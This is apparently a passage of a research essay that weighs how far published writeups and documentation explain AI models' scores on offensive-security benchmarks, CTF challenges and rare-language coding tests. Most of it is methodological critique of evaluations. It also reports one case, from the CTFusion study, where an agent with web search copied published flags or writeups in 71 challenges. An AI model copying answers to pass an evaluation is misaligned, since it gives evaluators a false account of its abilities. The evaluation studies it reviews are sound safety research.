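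Models learned to compare sizes when example comparisons made up 0.1 percent of the training data, but never did at 0.01 percent. Even then, they were more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often. The same phases appeared, in the same order, in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. So the old finding about arithmetic and the newer one about procedures don't really conflict, because a model can learn a general method and still apply it less reliably to unfamiliar cases.

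The 0.1 percent figure is not a general threshold. The example sentences in that experiment had exactly the same form as the test questions. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, 0.1 percent was too little when it covered only the easiest problems, but the models transferred the skill well when Zhang and colleagues included the full range of difficulty. The content of the few documents may therefore matter as much as their number.

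### Programming languages with little public code

Programming languages are probably the closest parallel to attack techniques outside security. Each language has its own rules and conventions, some have far more public code than others, and a program can check the results. Researchers can also set the same problem in several languages, which controls for much of the problem's difficulty.

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models on programming problems in nine languages. The models solved an average of 79 percent of problems in two very common languages, 62 percent in five less common ones and 9 percent in two new ones, Gleam and MoonBit. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on short standard problems and on a harder set.

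| Language | Public code repositories, July 2025 | Standard problems solved | Harder problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 91% | 78% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 84% | 59% |
| R | 981,000 | 64% | 55% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 82% | 65% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 64% | 54% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 72% | 52% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 60% | 32% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 8% | 1% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 13% | 1% |

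The scores don't rise log-linearly with the number of repositories. Python has about a thousand times as many repositories as Racket, and GPT-4o scored 31 points higher in Python on the standard problems. Racket has only about eight times as many as Gleam, yet GPT-4o scored 52 points higher in Racket. The gap in training data between Racket and Gleam was larger than that, since most of Gleam's repositories appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the drop is still very steep. Among the five middle languages, the number of repositories explains little. R has 44 times as many as Racket, but GPT-4o scored only 4 points higher in R on the standard problems. A model seems to need some minimum amount of code to learn a language at all, and above that level other things seem to matter more.

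Similarity to a common language also seems to help. The models did consistently better in Lua than in R, which has nearly twice as many repositories, and Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that this is because Lua is more like Python. The models could also solve trivial MoonBit problems whose solutions look the same in Java. On harder problems the similarity stopped helping, mostly because the models could not write valid code. In about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in the new languages, the code broke the basic rules of the language. In most of the other languages, the share was typically under 10 percent.

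The researchers collected 28 million tokens of material on Gleam and 14 million on MoonBit, which is very little by the standards of pretraining, and trained two open models further on them. Success on the harder problems rose to around 15 percent, and to more than 25 percent when they combined this training with the parameter changes that had taught a sister model to follow instructions.

All four models in that comparison are now old, but *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) found a similar gap in more recent ones. It tested them on 80 problems in five *esoteric* languages, which people invent as curiosities and almost nobody uses. Python has between 340 and 60,000 times as many repositories as each of these languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than about 11 percent, even with the language's documentation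 and five rounds of feedback from running its code.

The drop supports the documentation hypothesis less strongly than it appears to, because the experiment can't separate the effect of scarce documentation from that of difficulty. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are difficult by design. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, so even a simple program becomes long and fragile.

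In a follow-up three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) ran the same problems in four of the languages with agents that could edit files and test their programs any number of times. In the earlier tests, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had scored no more than 11.2 percent in any language. As an agent, it averaged 99.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9 percent, and the weakest of the six agents scored 11.3 percent.

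GPT-5.4 was in both studies, so its improvement can't have come from new training data. In the two hardest languages, the best agents often wrote a Python program that generated code in the target language. When the researchers banned this in Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. The agents had been using their knowledge of Python, which is well documented, to make up for weaker skills in Brainfuck, which is rare.

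The number of repositories also poorly predicted how well the agents did in each language. Brainfuck has about 2,000 repositories, far more than the other three languages, yet four of the six agents solved 15 percent of its problems or fewer. Whitespace has 125 repositories, and five of the six agents solved over 80 percent of its problems. Once agents could experiment, how hard a language was to write in seemed to matter more than how much others had written in it.

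The kind of help also mattered, and mid-level agents gained far more from working code than from an explanation. Sharma and colleagues gave weaker agents a written description of the strategy that Opus 4.6 had used, which made almost no difference in Brainfuck. They then supplied a small library of working helper code, with no solutions to the test problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 solved problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but the weakest Claude model only rose from 4 to 7. Counting code and advice as equal documents would hide this difference.

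Reinforcement learning is another way around a shortage of public code. *Agnostics* (2025) presents a training environment that scores a program only by what it does when run, so the same exercises work in nearly any programming language and need no example solutions in that language. Training can stall if the model is too weak in the language at the start. According to *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), small models make so many syntax errors in rare languages that they almost never earn a reward and have little to learn from.

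## Do published solutions make models better at attack tasks?

Security challenges allow a more direct test of documentation's effect than trivia questions or programming languages. Only some challenges have published solutions, so researchers can compare how models do on challenges with and without them. They can also give a model a solution and see how its performance changes. So far, the two methods seem to give conflicting results. In one large comparison, models did worse on challenges with official solutions online, but models do considerably better when given a writeup.

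### Challenges with and without official solutions

In *AICrypto*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 150 cryptography challenges from CTF competitions. Each model had three attempts per challenge, with up to 100 actions per attempt, and needed to succeed only once. Of the challenges, 85 had official solutions online. All 17 models did worse on these than on the other 65, solving an average of 27 percent against 42 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, solved 40 of the 85 (47.06 percent) and 44 of the 65 (67.69 percent).

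The published results wrongly list DeepSeek-V3's success rate on the challenges without official solutions as 10.59 percent. The model solved 9 of those 65 challenges, which is 13.85 percent. The printed figure is 9 out of 85, the model's score on the challenges with official solutions. Correcting it turns an apparent tie between the two groups into a small gap in the same direction as the other models' results.

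Gemini's gap is 20.6 percentage points. With success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n*₁ and *n*₂ challenges, the standard error of the difference is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

The standard error is about 7.9 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 36 points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but its size is very uncertain. The agreement among the 17 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same challenges. If the 85 happen to be harder, every model will do worse on them.

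Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the models' scores. This comparison can't establish that, though it may be true. Reading a solution is unlikely to make a model worse, so the two groups of challenges probably differ in some other way. Organisers who publish official solutions may run more ambitious contests, or may take more trouble to explain the challenges that few teams solved. The comparison also ignores writeups by players, so many of the 65 challenges may have public solutions too.

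AICrypto estimates human performance from scoreboards covering 100 of the challenges, on which the top ten participants in each contest averaged 81.2 percent. If the scoreboards show that these participants also did worse on the challenges with official solutions, difficulty would be the likely explanation for the models' lower scores on them.

### Old and new vulnerabilities

Comparing tasks from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff has similar problems. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on separate stages of an attack, using 12 simulated web systems with a total of 291 weaknesses. It found that models did not do consistently better across the stages on weaknesses disclosed before their cutoff than on all the other weaknesses.

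The results for individual stages are less neutral than this summary suggests. All nine models did better with the older flaws when finding weaknesses, but worse when producing a working exploit. Five of the models produced no working exploits for the older flaws, while success rates in the comparison group ranged from 29 to 75 percent.

Neither pattern is strong evidence about what the models remembered. The comparison group contains flaws disclosed after the cutoff, but also 83 weaknesses that were undisclosed or had no CVE entry. That second category includes weak passwords and configuration mistakes, which may be easier to exploit than a specific software flaw. In the finding stage, the models wrote queries for a web search service, so their success depended partly on what was online during the test. CVE entries follow a standard format and are easy to find, and the models identified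 on average only 17 percent of the weaknesses without one. In the exploit stage, the researchers gave every model the details of the flaw, so the models had little to recall.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents on new challenges by entering them in five live contests in the summer of 2025. It ran each of three models with each of two agent frameworks (the software that runs a model as an agent). The agents solved an average of 6.3 percent of the live challenges, compared with 14.4 percent of 180 public challenges from 2017 to 2023. All six combinations did better on the older public challenges.

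Contamination would produce this result, but so would harder contests. CTFtime uses participation, results and votes to give each contest a weight, which players treat as a rough guide to difficulty. The average weight was 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the old ones. Two contests account for this difference, since the other three each had a weight just under 25. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination.

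In a second experiment, they told the agents not to use any pretrained knowledge about the challenge. Successes on the old set fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, or from 13.6 to 9.7 percent. The researchers interpret this as suggesting that some of the original successes came from remembered solutions. I think this is weak evidence, because an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training, and it may also have discouraged the model from using general security knowledge. The drop could also be due to chance. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a gain of about 1 percentage point to a loss of about 9.

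### How difficulty can hide or reverse the effect

To reduce this problem, an analyst can put numbers into the earlier formula for density and difficulty:

success rate = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(1 + *n*) + *c* × log₁₀(*t*)

Here *n* is the number of published documents about a task, and *t* is the number of minutes a human expert needs for it, used as a measure of difficulty. As before, *b* is the gain in percentage points from each tenfold increase, now among tasks of equal difficulty. Adding 1 to *n* allows for tasks with no documents. Analysts would normally use logistic regression for individual successes and failures because it keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent, but the straight-line version is easier to follow.

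Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *a* is 130, *b* is 10 and *c* is −50. Every documented task has nine documents and every undocumented task has none. Easy tasks take an expert 10 minutes and hard ones take 100. A model then solves 90 percent of the documented easy tasks and 80 percent of the undocumented easy ones, compared with 40 and 30 percent for hard tasks. Documentation raises the success rate by 10 percentage points at both difficulty levels. But an analyst who ignores difficulty could estimate anything from a 40-point decrease to a 60-point increase, depending on the mix of easy and hard tasks in each group.

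| Easy tasks among the documented | Easy tasks among the undocumented | Success, documented | Success, undocumented | Apparent effect of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 70% | −20 points |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 55% | +10 points |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 40% | +40 points |

The gap in the first row is about the same as Gemini's in AICrypto, even though documentation helps with every task in the example. The last row could describe techniques that people write about because they are easy to teach.

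The regression works only if the data include both easy and hard tasks, with and without documentation. If every documented task is hard, no formula can separate the effect of documentation from the effect of difficulty. The regression also needs more tasks than most security benchmarks contain. Even with difficulty perfectly balanced, a study would need around 390 tasks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect when success rates are near 50 percent. AICrypto has 150 tasks in total. Testing more models on the same tasks would do little to make up for the shortage of tasks.

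### Knowing a technique and using it

Quiz results are hard to interpret for the same reason. All five models that Ji and colleagues tested did much worse without answer options. Their scores without options also fell as the original challenges got harder, in GPT-4o's case from nearly 80 percent on questions from the easiest challenges to about 45 percent on those from the hardest.

Every question came from a published writeup, so a complete lack of documentation can't explain the decline. The harder challenges may still have had fewer writeups or depended on techniques that people rarely describe. The researchers did not count the documents about each technique.

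AICrypto shows a similar gap between knowledge and practice. Its 135 multiple-choice questions on basic cryptography came from university exams and public practice sets, and experts reworded them, so they tested some of the best-documented material in the field. OpenAI's o3 answered 132 correctly, beating the best of three doctoral students who had a textbook to consult, but even with that knowledge it solved only 49.3 percent of the CTF challenges.

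When the experts read the failed attempts, they found that models often applied familiar attacks without checking whether the conditions for them held. In one case, o4-mini tried a known attack before confirming that the challenge had the property the attack required. This could mean that models rely too heavily on documented patterns, or that choosing the right method is harder than recalling it, which is also true for people.

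### Giving a model the writeup

Experiments that change what a model can read are more informative, because the challenges stay the same. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, ran six models on 658 challenges from contests held between 2011 and 2025. They ran each model once with only the challenge description and once with a matching writeup added to the prompt if they had found one. They removed the flags from the writeups so that a model could not copy the answer.

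The average number of solved challenges rose from 168 to 217 out of 658. This is an increase of 7.4 percentage points, not the 7.4 percent given in the paper, and a relative increase of 29 percent. Both figures understate the effect of writeups, because only 150 of the challenges had a matching one. If the whole gain came from those 150, a writeup raised the success rate on them by about 32 percentage points. The last column of the table gives this estimate for each model.

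| Model | Solved without writeups | Solved with writeups | Implied gain where a writeup existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 46.4% | 45 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 39.7% | 29 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.4% | 33.9% | 15 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 32.5% | 38 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 24.3% | 31 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 21.1% | 36 points |

Some of these differences are probably noise, since an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. But all six models improved, and differences in difficulty can't explain the improvement.

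This is good evidence that task-level documentation helps when a model can consult it. It also suggests that the models had not fully benefited from the same documents in training. The writeups came from CTFtime, and some of the contests took place more than a decade ago, so the training data may well have included some of the writeups. If the models could have reliably recalled and used those, providing them again would have made little difference. Recent models similarly can't always retrieve many of the obscure facts they have stored.

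In a related experiment, PentestEval ran GPT-4o through a fixed sequence of attack stages on the 12 simulated systems, and the model succeeded in 31 percent of runs. The researchers then replaced some of its intermediate results with answers from human experts. Success rose to 50 percent with the experts' list of weaknesses, to 53 percent when their judgement of which weaknesses applied to the system was added, and to 67 percent with their priorities as well. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures that remained to unreliable exploit writing. Each condition had only 36 runs, so the smaller increases are uncertain.

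In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested agents on known vulnerabilities with and without the CVE description, an experiment that still comes up often. According to the survey by He and colleagues, it covered 15 vulnerabilities and used OpenAI's GPT models. It is now mainly of historical interest, because later benchmarks are larger. CVE-Bench has 40 real flaws in web applications, and ExploitGym has 898 tasks. CyberGym improves on the same idea with four levels of help, which also show how much a crash trace or a fix adds.

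### Training on material from writeups

Giving a model a writeup doesn't show what the model would learn from training on it. *Cyber-Zero*, which has the same lead author as CTF-Dojo, comes closer to testing this. It used writeups to generate *trajectories* (step-by-step records of an agent working on a challenge) without running the challenges, then trained open models on 9,464 of these trajectories.

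In CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues instead had two existing models attempt real challenges, sometimes with writeups as hints, and kept only the runs that captured the flag. They removed the writeup text from the records of those runs and used 486 of them for training. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on three sets of challenges.

| Test set | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
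|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, high-school level (91 tasks) | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench, university level (192 tasks) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench, professional level (40 tasks) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

In both Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo, training on a modest amount of selected material made a model noticeably better at attack tasks. Cyber-Zero raised the overall score by 11.4 points. Smaller versions of the model gained 9 to 10 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky training run. CTF-Dojo produced almost as large a gain with about a twentieth as many records.

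It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the writeups. The records also contain examples of using a command line, reading error messages and continuing for dozens of steps. A model that is initially bad at these skills could improve without learning anything new about attacks. Comparing the trained model with the original can't separate the effect of these general skills from the effect of the writeups. A better control would be a third model trained on equally long records of ordinary programming work. If it improved by nearly as much, the content of the writeups would matter less than these scores suggest.

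CTF-Dojo's small number of records also suggests that the number of documents is a poor guide to how much a model gains. Each of the 486 records shows an approach that worked on a real challenge, while nobody had checked Cyber-Zero's records by running them. A few hundred tested examples may help a model as much as several thousand untested ones, although the two projects differed in other ways too. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose almost linearly as the researchers added records. That is faster than the log-linear pattern for facts, but 486 records are too few to show where the gains would level off.

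He and colleagues also cite Cipher, a model whose developers trained it on 300 writeups from the practice platform HackTheBox. It matched a general model ten times its size. This result also fits the weak form of the documentation hypothesis, but it doesn't show that models would fail without the writeups, since practice might have taught them the same skills.

The survey also concludes that reinforcement learning has let agents discover attack strategies that nobody had documented. If so, the strong form of the hypothesis is wrong for at least some techniques. But the claim is hard to verify, because a strategy missing from the examples a model trained on may still appear in an old blog post or a writeup in another language.

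Some of the gains in these projects did not come from documents. The CTF-Dojo team varied details of the test environment between attempts, such as file locations and installed software, which also helped agents get past faulty setups. Over four attempts, this raised the number of challenges solved from 156 to 217 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 169 to 211 for Qwen3-Coder. DeepSeek-V3 gained more from this than from writeups, though the two experiments used different numbers of attempts.

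### Reading at the time of use

Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of web access by giving one of their agents a search tool and telling it to begin each challenge with a web search. Its success rate on the old public challenges almost doubled, from 12.59 to 24.07 percent.

Much of the improvement came from copying. In 71 logged cases, the agent relied on a published answer. It copied the flag itself in 63 of them and used a writeup in the other 8. The search tool added about 62 solved challenges across the three models, so copying could account for the entire gain. The survey by He and colleagues describes the 71 cases as memorisation, but the agent had looked the answers up, so removing the documents from the training data would not have stopped the copying.

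Retrieval can also help without supplying the answer. Ji and colleagues built a database of techniques from CTF writeups and connected it to an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo. The agent searched the database twice, first with the code it was examining and later with the attack ideas it had generated. On 100 fairly easy challenges, the agent solved 73 with the database and 59 without it. On 200 harder ones, it solved 18 with the database and 13 without it.

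GPT-4 Turbo had already answered 86 percent of the multiple-choice questions about this kind of material correctly, but it still benefited from having the material in front of it, much as the models in CTF-Dojo did. On the easier set, the database helped it identify the right weakness in 82 challenges instead of 76 and solve 14 more challenges. So the database seems to have helped more with carrying out attacks than with recognising what to attack. Better tools mattered about as much. Removing the improved command line and specialist software while keeping the database reduced the number of solved challenges from 73 to 61.

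An agent that can find and apply one good explanation may therefore be able to use a technique with very little public documentation, even if the explanation was published after the agent's knowledge cutoff.

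## How much does the difficulty of the task explain?

Isolating the effect of documentation from that of difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how models perform. Many security researchers use the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. This measure predicts models' success reasonably well, and the tasks that models can complete have grown longer much faster than the public record can have grown. That trend is strong evidence that growth in documentation did not drive the recent progress. It is weaker evidence about why models do better with some techniques than others, partly because people also learn from writeups and so finish well-documented tasks sooner.

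### Timing people

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) rated 40 challenges from professional CTF competitions by how long the first team took to solve each one, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without guidance, none of the eight models tested solved a challenge that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at the quicker challenges succeeded. When the challenges were broken into smaller questions, the models passed the 11-minute mark only once, on a challenge that had taken the first team 52 minutes.

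Memorised solutions probably don't explain this pattern. Leaving aside Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly all the challenges that models solved were released after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Later scores on the same challenges are harder to interpret, because the organisers had published detailed writeups. The security company Irregular reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best Cybench score rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025.

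First solve times are a rough measure of difficulty because they record the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams, whose members may split up the work or leave a challenge until later. The UK AI Security Institute instead estimates how long one expert would need. It timed people on over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.

### From human time to a time horizon

Researchers use these times to calculate a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, borrowed the method from METR, a research non-profit that had applied it to software engineering. It fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures:

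P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − β)))

Here β is the difficulty of the task, measured as the logarithm of the human time. The model's ability, θ, is on the same scale, and *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With time in minutes and logarithms to base 2, each step on the scale is a doubling of task length. When β equals θ, the model succeeds half the time, so its 50 percent horizon is 2^θ minutes. For any other success rate *p*,

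horizon = 2^(θ − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*a*) minutes

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 120 minutes and *a* is 0.7. For a success rate of 80 percent, ln(0.8/0.2) is about 1.39, and dividing by 0.7 gives about 2. The 80 percent horizon is therefore 120 minutes halved twice, or about 30 minutes. On an eight-hour task, which is 120 minutes doubled twice, the model would succeed about 20 percent of the time.

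If human time had no bearing on models' success, *a* would be zero and there would be no horizon to report. Peters tested models released between 2019 and mid-2025 on tasks that take people from half a second to 25 hours. The fit was between 0.25 and 0.40, on a scale where 0 means human time does not help predict success and 1 means it predicts success perfectly. Those are good values for this statistic, but they leave plenty of room for other causes, including documentation. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because each model attempted each task only once.

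The best models in that study had a 50 percent horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every five months. A later study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, involved ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a 50 percent horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

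Three hours is 30 times as long as six minutes, but Opus 4.6 came out only about eight months after Peters's tests. At one doubling every 5.7 months, six minutes would have grown to about 16 in that time. Most of the difference must therefore come from the two studies' methods. Peters, for example, estimated most of the human times with help from AI and stopped each CTF attempt after 15 or 25 tool calls. Time horizons are much more useful for comparing models within one study than as absolute figures.

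### How fast the horizon has grown

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the 80 percent horizon on a fixed set of self-contained tasks. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or roughly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

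The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model from before Mythos Preview is left out. It is more sensitive to the choice of tasks, because only six of them take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the set can no longer be used to measure how far its abilities extend. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon.

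The institute's CTF results show a similar rise. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

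The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the latest result, from 1 December 2026. It describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 23 of their completed runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

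GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test even though the models had some advantages. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

Irregular tests models on private challenges, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test set, FrontierCyber, models attack current real-world software and hardware with no planted flaws. Another, CyScenarioBench, consists of long, multi-stage attacks. The table lists these results with the others.

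| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level CTFs (AI Security Institute) | None completed before April 2025 | 73%, April 2026 |
| Hard private tasks (Irregular) | Near zero until mid-2025 | About 60%, late 2025 |
| CyScenarioBench | 0% for all publicly evaluated models, end of 2025 | 59%, GPT-6 Astra |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 solved, GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 of 226 solved, GPT-6 Astra |
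| Zero Energy | Never solved, GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved in all 23 completed runs, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Could the public record have grown this much?

The public record has grown since 2024, partly because AI tools now write exploits, but it can't have grown nearly enough to produce these gains. BLOOM, the open model in the quiz experiments described earlier, gained about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, going from zero to 73 percent on expert-level challenges would take about a twenty-million-fold increase. Quiz questions are a poor guide to hacking, but even if the rate for hacking were three times as high, the record would have had to grow nearly three-hundredfold in a year.

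Using more computing power during an attack also improves models' performance, without any new training. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models using different amounts of computing power on two simulated networks, one of them industrial. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used, with no sign of levelling off. More computing power gives a model more chances to try things and recover from mistakes. It may also help with recall, since reasoning at length helped models retrieve obscure facts in experiments by Calderon and colleagues.

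A supporter of the documentation hypothesis could reply that training data can change even if the public record doesn't. Irregular lists "better-curated training data" among the likely causes of the 2025 gains, along with better reasoning and better software around the models. Developers can select the most instructive writeups, repeat them, or generate thousands of worked examples from them, as the Cyber-Zero project did. Newer models may also learn more from the same documents. Documentation could still matter a great deal, but a count of public documents would not reflect these changes.

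The strong form of the hypothesis is also about gaps between techniques, and a single time horizon can't test it because it averages over many techniques. If every score rose by the same amount, the horizon would lengthen but the gaps wouldn't change.

Irregular's results include a small breakdown by type of task. On the shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On avoiding detection, it scored 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But there were only 22 challenges in total, and the two that GPT-6 Astra never solved must both have been about avoiding detection, so two very hard tasks could account for much of the lack of improvement there. Irregular doesn't say how much has been published on each type of task.

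### Long operations

At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0 percent on CyScenarioBench, although these models could already do many of the individual parts of an attack. According to Irregular, they often wrote correct commands and suggested sensible next steps, but lost track of what they had learned about the network or failed to change plans when a route was blocked.

Irregular makes a similar diagnosis in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did well on short technical tasks and was the first such model Irregular had tested to solve a CyScenarioBench scenario, but it solved nothing in FrontierCyber. Irregular concludes that Kimi K3 seems to trail the best closed models less in basic security knowledge than in reliability over long operations.

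The AI Security Institute's comparison of open-weight and closed models supports the same conclusion. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on the longer simulated attacks it only matched one released seven months earlier. Developers of both kinds of model can collect much the same public web pages, so public documentation is unlikely to explain the delay.

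If all 32 steps of The Last Ones have to succeed and each is equally likely to fail, finishing 30 percent of the time requires a success rate of about 96.3 percent per step, and finishing 60 percent of the time requires about 98.4 percent. That small difference per step would be enough to explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview, although with ten attempts each, chance could explain it too.

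Models' weakness in long operations could also come from a lack of documentation. CTF writeups mostly cover compact puzzles, and their authors tend to leave out dead ends. Incident reports rarely explain how attackers chose between options. Training data drawn from this material would contain thousands of examples of individual steps but very few complete records of a long attack.

This explanation is reasonable for the 2025 scores, but it does not easily explain the later ones. Within a few months, closed models began solving CyScenarioBench scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 percent. The supply of detailed attack records did not grow comparably in that time. Models more likely learned persistence and error recovery from practice on other long tasks, such as programming, and applied those skills to attacks.

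Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company builds each scenario from an analysis of real incidents, then creates a new private environment for it. This rules out documentation of the specific tasks but not of the techniques, so the results don't show that models can manage without documented techniques. Irregular also notes that Kimi K3 was particularly good at adapting public exploit techniques to unfamiliar settings.

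### Results that nobody had published

A model can't have read about a result that nobody has written down. The clearest example is the attack on HAWK that Anthropic published in July 2026. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to check that information is authentic, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. It was a candidate for an American standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

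Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the standards process on 29 July, the day after publication, according to The Hacker News (2026). The project also produced an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affects systems in use.

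The researcher helped partly by encouraging the model. In some of the prompts, reproduced in Willison (2026), the researcher complains that models assume such problems are impossible and don't try, and repeatedly tells the model to look for something new. If models do give up too easily on well-studied ciphers, the cause may be the large literature describing those ciphers as secure. Documentation would then sometimes hold a model back, but a few prompts are only weak evidence for this.

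Models have also found new flaws in ordinary software. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including in a widely used database system and in mobile devices. SecurityWeek reports that the model found two more during an OpenAI test meant to cover recently disclosed flaws. In the Zero Energy test, the models had no internet access and were the first to attempt the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the AI Security Institute observed the models forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

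These results rule out documentation of the task itself as a general explanation for what models can do, but documentation of techniques could still be one, because a new result can combine well-known parts. The vulnerability researcher whom Ptacek quoted made this point about software bugs, and it also applies to HAWK. The scheme's design was public, and the attack reduces the work required for a widely studied type of mathematical computation.

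But human experts had the same literature for two years and did not find the attack, so access to the parts was not enough. Finding it also took the ability to combine them, or the patience to keep trying combinations, and both have more to do with the task's difficulty than with documentation. The recombination argument may also be too broad, because nearly all research builds on published work. If every new result counts as recombination, no discovery could count against the documentation hypothesis.

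A more useful test would be whether models make discoveries where even the parts are undocumented. None of these examples comes close, because cryptography, databases and company networks all have large public literatures. A program can also quickly check many of the results, so ease of checking could explain the successes too.

### What human time leaves out, and what it includes

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for models. The AI Security Institute says that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and that it easily completes others that people find hard. The Institute gives no examples, but two from Macaulay and colleagues fit: persuading a CTF's organisers in person (hard for AI) and attacking web browsers (hard for people).

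Experts also misjudge which tasks will be difficult for models. Irregular sorts FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but this explains little of GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the lower three categories, where it solved 14 percent of the easy challenges, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 percent, so it did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite, so the predictions are still partly informative.

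A more basic problem is that the time humans take on a task, like the competition scores discussed earlier, already partly reflects documentation. Experts also work faster on tasks they have done before. Peters relied on this when choosing very short tasks, limiting them to ones that security experts probably do often. The shortest tasks are therefore likely to be among the best documented. A model that learned only from documentation would also do well on them, and an analyst might attribute its success to their low difficulty.

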